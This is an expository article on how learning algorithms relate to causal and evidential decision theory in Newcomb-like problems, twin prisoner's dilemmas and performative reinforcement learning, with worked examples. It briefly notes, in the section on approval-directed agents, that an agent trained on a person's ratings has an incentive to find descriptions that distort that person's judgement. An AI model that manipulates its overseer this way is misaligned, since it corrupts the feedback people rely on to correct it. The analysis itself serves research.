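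Researchers in performative reinforcement learning, which studies policies that change their own environment, use the same fixed-point idea. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, and performatively optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded. In their one-state example, act *a* gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and act *b* gives 1/2 + εθ, where θ is the probability of taking *a* and ε is small and positive. Always taking *b* is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 earns an average of 1/2 + ε/8 per step, but it isn't stable, because *b* then gives a higher reward than *a*.

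Mandal and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining, which treats the environment as fixed within each round, can reach a stable policy if the objective penalises concentrating behaviour in a few states and acts, and if that penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the environment responds. The resulting policy is stable for the penalised objective but only approximately stable for the original one. Without such a penalty, the learner may never reach a stable policy, even if one exists.

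### Learners that never settle

Death in Damascus is a simple example of a problem where a learner can fail to converge. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries something else. If ε shrinks towards zero but exploration never ends, the learner could converge only to the even mix of Damascus and Aleppo, since no other policy is strongly ratifiable. But it always chooses one city with much higher probability than the other, so it never mixes evenly. Instead, it keeps switching between them, favouring each city until the other looks better.

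Softmax learners can mix more evenly. They take each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the act's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. If the estimates for two acts differ by much less than β, the learner takes them with almost equal probability.

Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy is to flee to Aleppo two thirds of the time. It is also the best policy, earning about 6.7 on average, while always fleeing earns 5. The temperature after n steps was 1/nᵏ, so a smaller k meant slower cooling. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each cooling rate and counted a run as successful if the learner valued fleeing at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. Learners reliably found the ratifiable mix if they cooled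 slowly enough.

Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, which the same researchers designed as a counterexample, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each of three acts a third of the time. Near that policy, an act gets a higher reward if the learner already takes it more often. For example, if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the paper's reward formula gives the three acts about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The most probable act gets the highest reward, so it becomes more probable and the policy moves away from the even mix. When the policy is far from even, each act's reward is the probability of the next act in a cycle, so no act can stay the most probable permanently either.

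The theorem for this problem covers learners that explore forever, use the same learning rate for every act, and become increasingly sensitive to small differences between estimates, as softmax learners do as their temperature falls. With probability one, such a learner's policy never converges.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors appears to cause similar trouble. The opponent plays each shape with the same probability as the learner, and the learner scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Playing each shape a third of the time is ratifiable and scores −3 on average. Always playing rock scores 0, because every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would then score 1. In the paper's simulations, softmax learners did not settle, and ε-greedy learners kept switching between shapes at longer and longer intervals. The researchers conjecture, without proof, that slowly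 cooling softmax learners cannot converge in this game.

### How often a learner takes each act

A learner's policy can keep changing while the share of time it spends on each act approaches a limit. For one-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove that these long-run shares must meet three conditions. The conditions apply to learners that play almost deterministically at any given time, such as ε-greedy learners with fading exploration.

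1. Acts with positive long-run shares must all earn the same amount when the learner plays each of them consistently. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so a learner whose shares converge cannot divide its time 70 to 30 between them.
2. If several acts have positive shares, then for each of them some other act must look at least as good while the learner mostly plays the first. Otherwise the learner would eventually stay with one act for good.
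3. An act that the learner keeps exploring, but whose share falls to zero, must pass one of two tests. Either it pays no more than the regular acts earn when the learner tries it while mostly playing one of them, or it earns less than they do when the learner plays it consistently. This condition assumes that nearly all the exploration takes place while the learner is mostly playing a regular act.

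In Death in Damascus, these conditions imply that both cities must have positive shares if the shares converge. But dividing time between two nearly fixed policies gives the man much less reward than choosing between the cities with equal probability each time, because Death can predict the current favourite. With exploration at 1%, his average reward is 20 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for choosing with equal probability.

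Under these conditions, a learner in Newcomb's problem can one-box nearly all the time without ever settling on one-boxing. Consistent two-boxing earns only 5, compared with 10 for consistent one-boxing, so two-boxing's long-run share of choices can be zero even though it earns 15 when a regular one-boxer tries it.

This could happen, for example, to an ε-greedy learner whose estimates are simple averages of past rewards. Suppose it has one-boxed many times for about 10 each. Its first exploratory two-boxing pays 15, so its estimate for two-boxing is now higher. The predictor then expects two-boxing, and the next two attempts pay 5 each. The average for two-boxing falls to 25/3, or about 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. The next exploratory two-boxing pays 15 again, which raises the average to 10, and the pattern continues.

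In the long run, each time the learner two-boxes to explore leads it to two-box deliberately about once. With exploration at 1%, it two-boxes roughly 2% of the time, and this share shrinks as exploration fades. The action it values most keeps changing, so its policy never converges and the main theorem does not apply. But a learner that starts out regularly two-boxing will keep doing so, because one-boxing then pays nothing on almost every try.

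This kind of one-boxing relies on a misleading average. The learner's estimate of about 10 for two-boxing combines rewards of 15 and 5 that it earned under different policies, but under any single policy two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies a learner without this problem. After each round, the learner finds the value of every act under its current policy and shifts probability towards the better ones. At least in one-state problems, the collection of policies it has used approaches a form of average stability, meaning that no fixed alternative would have earned more, on average, in the environments those policies produced. In Newcomb's problem, only consistent two-boxing is stable in this sense, because two-boxing would earn 5 more than one-boxing in each of those environments.

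In problems with several steps, averaging may not be enough. Mandal describes a chain of stages, each with a safe act and one that may end the run with no reward. The environment sets the safe act to be whichever one is worse for the deployed policy. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe act ends the run 20% of the time. A policy that chooses almost evenly at each stage survives about 35% of the time. If each act is the safe one in half the runs, a policy that always takes the same act would survive about 55% of the time, provided the environment did not respond to it. Small changes to the near-even policies reveal no improvement, but a large change would do better in the same environments. Mandal proves that every mixture of policies in such a chain leaves a gap of this kind.

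### What ratifiability implies about CDT

Like CDT, a strongly ratifiable policy treats the prediction or the copy's policy as fixed and takes the act with the best effects. But the theorem does not prove that the learner converges to CDT.

Ratifiability began as a part of EDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey distinguished a decision from the act it selects, and proposed that an agent should make only decisions it would still endorse once it knows it has made them. Someone who decides to take one box has learned that the opaque box is probably full. If the act itself gives no further evidence about the box, two-boxing now looks $1,000 better by EDT's own formula. Two-boxing also looks better to someone who has decided to take both boxes, so it is the only ratifiable choice for Jeffrey's version of EDT too. Bell and colleagues' model has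 a similar structure, with the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

Jeffrey later accepted that ratification does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case. The philosopher James Joyce argues that the reasons for requiring ratification are causal, so a theory that requires it is no longer purely evidential. If Joyce is right, the theorem supports the causal side a little more, but it still doesn't single out a procedure that compares causal effects.

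CDT also does not always require ratifiability. In its simplest form, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects given its present beliefs, and in Death in Damascus each choice then gives the man a reason to prefer the other. Some causal decision theorists add a ratification requirement, which he can meet by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius argue that rational deliberation may end in probabilities for the two acts, while Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reply that it should end in a choice. A learner that settles on the even mix is closer to Joyce and Arntzenius's view. But the even mix is also the policy that earns the most, so settling on it is no evidence that the learner ignores its policy's effect on Death.

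Nash equilibrium is a closer match. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect every time. Results on learning in games are similar. Bell and colleagues compare their learners to fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's past behaviour. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and in some games it never converges.

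A CDT agent can one-box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation, as in Neal's aside about conscious simulations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this idea to Newcomb-like problems in general. They look for reasonable beliefs about one's own location under which CDT recommends what the best policy would do. The learners in the ratifiability theorems have no such beliefs. They estimate reward, and the theorems describe the policies those estimates can support.

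### How far the proofs extend

The proofs that common algorithms have accurate estimates in the limit cover only tabular learners, which are far simpler than neural networks. The theorems on strong and weak ratifiability would also apply to a network if its estimates converged to the true values, but nothing guarantees that they will. The results on long-run shares cover only one-state problems, and Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work. In their simulations, convergence was often slow even on very simple problems, so a training run may end well before the learner reaches its limiting policy.

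The theorems also assume that the learner assigns values to acts, so a method that compares whole policies can avoid the result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that calculates the expected reward of each policy on a list, taking the predictor's response into account, and then samples an act from the best one. In Newcomb's problem, with boxes holding 1 and 10, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game. However, the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem.

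An agent can also learn the policy's effect from experience. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* deploys slightly different policies and compares their total rewards. In Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, a policy that one-boxes 51% of the time averages 7.55, and one that does so 49% of the time averages 7.45. The slope is therefore 0.1/0.02 = +5, which favours one-boxing. The algorithm provably approaches the best policy if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the objective includes a bonus for randomness that is large enough relative to the strength of that response.

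## Training set-ups that favour one-boxing and cooperation

The results on two-boxing and defection share the assumption that, once the policy is known, the sampled act gives no further information about the box or the copy. In some training set-ups this assumption is false, and the same learning methods can then favour one-boxing and cooperation.

### Repeating what has worked

An agent can learn without any theory of causes by repeating whatever has worked before, a rule known as the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) applies this rule to a series of Newcomb-like problems. In each new problem, the agent takes the action that was followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. An agent that learns this way ends up following EDT.

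Over many rounds, the average reward following act a approaches E[R | a], which is what EDT maximises. If a predictor is right about each individual choice 90% of the time, these averages approach EDT's figures of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising. This may be because people usually learn what causes what by trial and error.

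The result seems to conflict with the theorem that value-based learners can settle only on two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Those learners also prefer acts with a high average reward.

### Predictors of acts and predictors of policies

The two results are about different predictors. Take all the runs that come from one policy, and let k be the probability that the box is full when the agent one-boxes minus the probability that it is full when the agent two-boxes. With boxes of 5 and 10, the average reward for one-boxing exceeds the average for two-boxing by

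10k − 5.

If the predictor predicts each act with accuracy c, the box is full with probability c after one-boxing and 1 − c after two-boxing, so k = 2c − 1. At 90% accuracy, k is 0.8 and one-boxing earns 3 more than two-boxing. If the prediction depends only on the policy, k is 0 and one-boxing earns 5 less.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let k be the corresponding difference in the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2k − 1 more than defecting. In both problems, learning favours one-boxing or cooperation only if k is above 0.5. With Newcomb's original prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, k only has to be above 0.001.

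The law of effect therefore leads to EDT with either kind of predictor, but EDT recommends two-boxing to an agent that already knows its policy if the predictor, like the agent, knows only the policy. Bell and colleagues also point out that the learners in the theorem choose policies but assign values to acts, whereas in most earlier work, including Oesterheld's note and a 2001 paper by Max Albert and Ronald Heiner, the learner assigns a value to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy. A learner of the earlier kind that tried out "always one-box" and "always two-box" would record 10 for the first and 5 for the second.

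A predictor can have a high success rate without tracking individual acts. Suppose a language model one-boxes 90% of the time, and the predictor runs it once in advance and forecasts the same act. The forecast is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But the trial run and the real run are independent samples, so the box is full 90% of the time whichever act the model takes. So k is 0, and training still favours two-boxing. To forecast a randomly sampled act, the predictor needs access to the source of the randomness. Switching off random sampling would make the forecast exact, but the model would then give the same response every time, and training would have no differing responses to compare.

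A predictor could also read the model's reasoning before filling the box. Training would then favour reasoning that leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. This could easily happen when AI agents read each other's messages. It isn't a true Newcomb problem, though, because part of the response causally affects what is in the box.

### Simulated repair robots

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested ordinary learning algorithms on a problem where the prediction does track the act. Two underwater robots find two leaking oil wells, and each can repair a leak or leave it. If both repair, each loses 2,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one repairs, it loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. A robot's payoff in thousands is therefore 2y − x − 3, where x is 1 if it repairs and 0 if not, and y is the same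 for the other robot. These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, each lowered by three.

In the Newcomb version, a prediction with a fixed accuracy replaces the second robot's choice. One learner used SARSA with a step size of 0.1 and explored 10% of the time. Another averaged its past rewards. Each learned for 10,000 steps, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. Both learners left the leak alone when accuracy was close to zero and repaired it when accuracy was high. They switched at an accuracy of about 0.75, where k is 0.5 and the two acts have equal expected payoffs. Near that point, SARSA chose roughly at random, while the averaging learner chose the act with the higher expected payoff more consistently.

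Meyer and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma version, in which the other robot repairs with a fixed probability whatever the learner does. The learners then stopped repairing unless they received the sum of both robots' payouts. So with the same individual payoffs and algorithms, correlation between the two robots' choices was enough to reverse the result.

The paper sometimes describes the 0.75 threshold as the probability that the other robot repairs, but in its formula this number is the probability that the two choices match. The experiment also builds in the correlation. It is good evidence of what a learner does when an act predicts the other party's response, but it gives no reason to expect such a correlation in ordinary training.

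### Shared random seeds

Copies can act alike by sharing a random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of pseudo-random draws. Two copies of a language model with the same weights, prompt and seed should give the same response. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then always earns 1 and defecting always earns 0. Here k is 1, so a standard policy gradient favours cooperation. If the copies share a seed in only some games, k is the fraction of games in which they do, and training favours cooperation if k is above one half.

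The match need not be perfect. Suppose each copy gives a one-word answer and cooperates if a shared random number between 0 and 1 falls below its own probability of cooperating. If slightly different prompts give the copies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens 10% of the time. For the more cooperative copy, k is still 0.875. Long responses would probably match less well, because one different word near the beginning can change everything after it.

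Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this correlation by accident. GRPO needs varied responses to the same prompt, so it samples them independently. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, each response played against separately sampled responses from its group, and the model learned to defect. One response from the start of that training chose to cooperate because identical copies would give identical outputs, though it also considered that different seeds might make the outputs differ. A trainer who wanted the outputs to match could grade each response as if the copy had given the same one, without running the model a second time.

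### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that vary the weights instead of the acts. A textbook chapter, Packt's *Evolution strategies*, describes the approach that Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. In each round, the trainer makes several copies of the current weights θ, adds different random noise to each, and measures how well each version performs. The trainer then moves θ towards the noise that went with better performance:

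Δθ = (α / nσ) Σ (Fᵢ − F̄) εᵢ.

Here n is the number of versions, εᵢ is the noise in version i, σ sets the size of the noise, Fᵢ is that version's score and F̄ is the average score. OpenAI contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, which explores by adding noise to the acts.

This difference matters when a version plays against its own copy, because the score of a whole policy includes the copy's response. If one version cooperates 20% of the time in the twin prisoner's dilemma and another 80%, their average scores against their own copies are 0.2 and 0.8, so an evolution strategy moves towards the more cooperative one.

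But if someone pools all the runs from both versions and compares acts, defection looks better. Let x be 1 when a player cooperates, and let y be 1 when its copy does. The covariance of cooperation with reward, which is positive if cooperating runs earn more than average, is

Cov(x, 2y − x) = 2Cov(x, y) − Var(x) = 2Var(p) − Var(x).

The last step holds because the copies choose independently for a given p, so their choices are correlated only through variation in p. With equal numbers of runs from each version, Var(p) is 0.3² = 0.09 and Var(x) is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07. If the versions instead cooperate 5% and 95% of the time, Var(p) is 0.2025 and the covariance is +0.155.

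| | Versions at 0.2 and 0.8 | Versions at 0.05 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the less cooperative version | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average reward of the more cooperative version | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Average reward of all cooperating runs | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average reward of all defecting runs | 0.64 | 0.19 |

Within each version, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. But in the pooled runs, an act is also evidence of which version took it. When the versions cooperate at rates of 0.2 and 0.8, k is 0.36, and this evidence is too weak to make up for the lost point. At rates of 0.05 and 0.95, k is 0.81 and cooperating runs earn more. Selection between whole policies favours the more cooperative version in both cases, however close together the two rates are.

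This works only if the copy has the same noise in its weights. If each version instead plays against the original weights, which cooperate half the time, a version that cooperates with probability p earns 2 × 0.5 − p on average. The less cooperative version then earns 0.8 and the more cooperative one 0.2. Because the opponent behaves the same way whichever version is being scored, the evolution strategy moves towards defection. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to examine the altered weights. A predictor that has studied only the original model will fill the box equally often for every version, so two-boxing versions will score higher.

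Evolution strategies are a realistic option for language models. The IT company Cognizant (2026) reports that they are practical at modern model sizes, improve performance on Sudoku and the ARC-AGI puzzles, and give more consistent results between runs than reinforcement learning. A forum summary, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, describes large gains over reinforcement learning on a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, especially for smaller models. None of these tasks includes a copy or a predictor, so they don't select for either choice in Newcomb-like problems. A developer who trained several models and kept the one whose copies worked best together would also be selecting whole policies, even if each model had been trained with a policy gradient.

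### Evolving populations

In other evolutionary models, agents with different decision procedures compete directly. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated 10,000 agents that met in random pairs to play one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. At the start, a third were CDT agents, which always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Each agent saw a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. At first, the FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent.

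In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. After each generation, high earners were more likely to reproduce, low earners were more likely to die, and 0.1% of agents mutated to a random type. FDT came to dominate when the signal was at least about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they behaved exactly like defectors and spread at the same rate. When defectors began with a majority of about nine to one, FDT took over only if there was mutation, and otherwise the ratio stayed about the same.

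The signal plays a similar role to the shared noise in an evolution strategy, because it makes whether an opponent cooperates depend on the agent's type. The result also depends on the signals being honest. A lone defector that sent FDT's signal would have earned about 7.8 per game in the first generation, more than any of the types in Topper's model, which includes no such defector.

The simulation does not favour FDT over every alternative either. It has no EDT agents, and agents that always cooperated with apparent FDT agents would have earned just as much in the first generation. It also differs greatly from how developers train language models, since a training run usually adjusts a single set of weights rather than breeding rival decision procedures that can recognise each other.

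### Learning from other agents' records

Shared seeds and shared noise are hidden common causes, since each affects both the agent's act and its copy's response. Such causes are rarely a problem in online learning, where an agent learns from its own attempts. The reason, according to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024), is that the agent has access to all the observations its choices were based on, and once a learner accounts for every direct cause of an act, any remaining association between the act and later rewards is the act's effect.

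Offline learning uses records of someone else's behaviour, and the records may leave out what that person knew. In one of the paper's examples, a player is more likely both to shoot and to score when healthy. A coach who can't see injuries will overestimate the value of shooting. Suppose half the players are healthy. Healthy players shoot 80% of the time and score on 50% of their shots, while injured players shoot 20% of the time and score on 10%. The records will show goals from 42% of shots, but if all the players shot equally often, only 30% of shots would succeed. A player who learned from experience while aware of the injury would not make this mistake.

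The smoking lesion has the same structure. A learner that saw only who smoked and how well their lives went would find that smokers did worse and would learn to abstain. If it instead chose at random whether to smoke, it would find that smoking improved its results, because its choices would have no connection with the lesion. Offline data can therefore lead to EDT's answer even where it looks like a mistake. The same bias favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the records come from many people whose individual choices the predictor foresaw, one-boxers will be richer on average, and a learner that copies the most successful choice will take one box.

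An environment that responds to the policy can also cause problems for online learners, many of which keep a replay buffer of experience from earlier policies. Schulte and Poupart count using such a buffer as online learning, because the old policies relied on the same observations as the new one. But if the copy or predictor also responded to those old policies, the policy that produced each run is another hidden common cause. A buffer with equal numbers of games from policies that cooperated 5% and 95% of the time would show cooperation earning 0.81 and defection 0.19, as in the pooled runs above. Recording which policy produced each game would remove the problem.

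Policy-gradient training of language models mostly uses fresh responses, so this effect should be small. If half the data came from a policy that cooperated 50% of the time and half from one that cooperated 52% of the time, k would be about 0.0004, far below the 0.5 that the twin prisoner's dilemma requires.

Training on selected transcripts can favour cooperation. Suppose a developer has two models each play against a copy of itself, with one model cooperating 20% of the time and the other 80%. The developer keeps every transcript in which the player earned at least one point, and trains a new model to imitate them. A player earns at least one point exactly when its copy cooperates, so 68% of the kept transcripts show cooperation, compared with 50% of the originals. If all the transcripts had come from a single model, this filter would have left the share of cooperation unchanged. Of the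 set-ups in this section, this is perhaps the most likely to arise unintentionally. Schulte and Poupart also warn that imitation can mislead when the demonstrator can see more than the imitator, as may be true of the people whose writing a language model learns from.

### Learners that evaluate whole policies

Some researchers have built agents specifically for environments that respond to the agent's policy. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested in Newcomb's problem is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world cannot include the full truth. A standard Bayesian agent gives each possible model a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy whose worst case among them is best.

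For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, their predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2c − 1) + (1 − c), where c is its accuracy. With boxes of 1 and 10, the policy's average reward is therefore

10[p(2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + (1 − p),

which has a slope of 20c − 11 in p. The slope changes sign at c = 0.55, which is why the agent switched to one-boxing there. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. A policy gradient in the same environment would follow a slope of −1 at any level of accuracy, because this predictor too reads only the policy.

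The worst-case rule did not affect this result, because the agent had only one model of the problem to consider. A Bayesian agent that compared the same policies would also take one box.

The worst-case rule mattered in the other experiments, which tested caution. In one, an agent chose repeatedly between two levers that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In 99% of the simulated worlds, the better lever also carried a small risk of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% of worlds were dangerous suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Given the correct figure, the Bayesian agent that always chose the lever with the higher estimated value did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were dangerous, caution reduced the infra-Bayesian agent's reward. Its median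 shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

These agents handle only single-step problems with a few possible outcomes, and a language model has far too many policies to list and compare. Bell and colleagues mention the more scalable idea of training a network to predict expected reward from a description of the policy. In principle, such a network could learn that policies earn more when they one-box more often. It would need experience of many policies in environments that respond to them, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical the method would be.

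## How the way reward is computed can decide the outcome

In the set-ups so far, the agent's reward was its own payoff, such as the money in the boxes or the points in the game. Two other ways of computing reward can reverse which theory training selects for. When trainers cannot measure the payoff, they may have a person or another model estimate how well the agent did. CDT and EDT disagree about how to value an act, so the estimate can depend on which theory the judge follows. Trainers can also reward each agent for what its whole team achieves.

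### An agent and its overseer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whatever act they expect an overseer to score most highly. Oesterheld uses them as a model of reinforcement learning, with the overseer in place of the reward function. The model is a causal graph for a single decision:

- The agent takes an act *a*. One part of the world's history influences the act, and the act influences another part.
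- The overseer makes an observation *o*, which any part of that history may influence.
- The overseer computes the reward R from the act, the observation or both, and may also have private information about how to score.

The overseer knows everything the agent knows, and wants the reward to reflect U, the value of the outcome. An EDT overseer gives the reward E[U | a, o], and a CDT overseer gives E[U | do(a), o]. The agent then maximises its expected reward, using either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. The overseer and the agent therefore each use a decision theory, and the two may conflict.

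Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that E[U | a, o] is the most accurate estimate of how well things went. A CDT overseer objects only to using that formula to choose an act. But the agent will choose its act by whatever formula the overseer scores with, so the overseer must either give a less accurate score or encourage a choice that CDT considers bad. Oesterheld assumes that a CDT overseer gives the less accurate score.

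### When the overseer sees the payoff

Suppose the overseer of an agent in Newcomb's problem counts the money the agent takes home and gives that amount as the reward. The overseer has nothing to estimate, so it doesn't matter which formula it would have used, and the agent follows its own decision theory. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent one-boxes because it expects a higher reward from doing so, and a CDT agent two-boxes because it expects 1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box contains.

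The general proof assumes only that, once the overseer has the observation, knowing the act wouldn't change its estimate. Both of the overseer's formulas then give the same estimate for each observation. The agent averages these estimates, weighting each by the probability of its observation. An EDT agent uses the probability given the act, and a CDT agent uses the probability if an outside intervention set the act. By the law of total expectation, averaging the estimates over the possible observations gives the estimate one would make before observing anything. The EDT agent therefore maximises E[U | a] and the CDT agent maximises E[U | do(a)], just as they would without an overseer.

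### When the overseer sees only the act

Suppose that the money goes somewhere the overseer cannot see. An EDT overseer who learns that the agent took one box infers that the box was probably full and gives a score of 900,000. The overseer gives two-boxing a score of 101,000. A CDT agent cannot affect what is in the box, but it can affect its score because the overseer sees its act, so it takes one box for purely causal reasons.

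The reverse happens with a CDT overseer. If this overseer thinks the box has an even chance of being full, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing scores 501,000. An EDT agent that knows this takes both boxes.

In general, the reward now depends only on the act and on the overseer's private information, which is independent of the act, so no hidden common cause links the act to the reward. E[R | a] therefore equals E[R | do(a)], and both kinds of agent choose the act that the overseer's formula ranks highest.

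| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | two boxes | two boxes |
| CDT | EDT | two boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | two boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

Standard causal graphs leave out the purely logical connection between two copies that run the same code. Oesterheld suggests adding the shared algorithm's output to the graph as a common cause of both copies' actions, and expects the results to still hold.

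The model also assumes an agent that already understands its situation and follows CDT or EDT. Oesterheld leaves open which theory reinforcement learning algorithms follow, but the second result also applies to an ordinary policy gradient. If the score for each act is fixed, the policy cannot affect it, so the update does not miss any such effect. Training then favours the act the overseer scores higher, even when the predictor reads only the policy.

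### When the overseer sees some of both

Most real overseers would base rewards on both the act and its results. Oesterheld treats the two pure cases as limits that help us understand the mixed ones.

Suppose an EDT overseer sees the money 499 times out of 500 and otherwise has to judge by the act, and a CDT agent does not know in advance which it will be. Two-boxing earns 1,000 more if the overseer sees the money, but one-boxing earns 799,000 more if it does not. Weighted by these odds, two-boxing gains 998 from the first possibility and loses 1,598 from the second, so the agent takes one box. It would take both only if the overseer judged by the act less than once in 800 times.

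Similarly, an EDT agent with a CDT overseer takes one box as long as the overseer sees the money in more than 1 in 800 cases. With these prizes, a little evidential reasoning by either the agent or the overseer is enough to produce one-boxing. If the prizes were closer in size, the choice would depend more on how often the overseer sees the result.

According to Oesterheld, if designers want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, the overseer must assign the reward before learning anything new about the world. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow down learning. If they instead want the overseer to look at both the act and the world, they need to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

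### What the overseer knows about the policy

An EDT overseer does not always favour one-boxing. In the version of Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, where the predictor reads only the policy, the agent's act gives the overseer evidence about the box's contents only if the overseer is unsure of p, the agent's probability of one-boxing.

Suppose the overseer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the agent takes one box, 0.9 becomes more likely, and the estimated chance of a full box rises to 0.82. If it takes both, the estimate falls to 0.18. One-boxing therefore scores 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. But if the overseer has already seen the same policy take one box in three other responses, p is almost certainly 0.9. One more response changes that estimate very little, so one-boxing scores about 9.0 and two-boxing about 13.9.

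One commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* described a reward model with this kind of knowledge as having a tickle defence. An evidential judge who compares many responses to the same prompt could therefore reward the act that CDT recommends, but this depends on the size of the prizes. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the small amount of evidence left after seeing three other responses is worth about $9,600, which is more than the $1,000 gained by two-boxing, so the judge would still favour one-boxing.

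### When another model grades the work

Developers can often check an answer directly, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known result. They are then like an overseer who sees the payoff. For advice, plans and other work that is hard to check, they may have a second model score the response. If nobody has carried out the plan yet, the grader judges only the act, so how it evaluates Newcomb-like problems can affect the score.

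In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a grader might see only one player's response and estimate how many points it will earn. If the grader reasons evidentially and expects the copy to make the same choice 90% of the time, it gives cooperation 0.8 and defection 0.2, so training favours cooperation. If it reasons causally, it gives cooperation one point less than defection, so training favours defection. A grader that also sees the copy's response can look up the payoff in the table, so its decision theory doesn't affect the reward.

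A developer could unintentionally pass on a grader's decision theory this way. The effect is probably small at present, since few graded tasks involve a copy or a predictor. It also requires a capable grader, because a weaker one might fail to notice that one copy's choice is evidence about another's. The commenter who raised the tickle defence thought that training with a reward model would consistently lead to EDT only if the reward model was not much less capable than the agent, and noted that developers might use the same model in both roles.

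Designers can also rely on the overseer's judgement deliberately. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* lists as an advantage of approval-directed agents that their designers need not commit to a decision theory. If the designers' best theory led to acts that people could recognise as repugnant, the overseer would give those acts low scores. For the same reason, errors in the agent's own decision theory should do little harm.

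Oesterheld's results support this argument when the overseer judges acts without seeing their results, which is how Oesterheld understands Christiano's proposal. If the overseer rewards observed results, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. Arbital also warns that an agent trained on a person's ratings has an incentive to find acts whose description alone distorts that person's judgement. Whichever decision theory the grader favours, they might then reward a convincing argument for one-boxing or two-boxing rather than the choice they would make on reflection.

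### Reward for the whole team

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, paying each copy the sum of both payoffs, x + y, makes training favour cooperation. Rewards can also be partly shared. *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, a 2026 forum post, describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called team spirit, which ranged from 0 to 1, determined how much weight each agent's reward gave to the team's average instead of its own result. With team spirit t, a copy's reward in the twin dilemma would be

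(1 − t)(2y − x) + t(x + y)/2.

Cooperating changes this by −1 + 1.5t, so training favours cooperation only if t is above two thirds. With less sharing than that, the copies still learn to defect.

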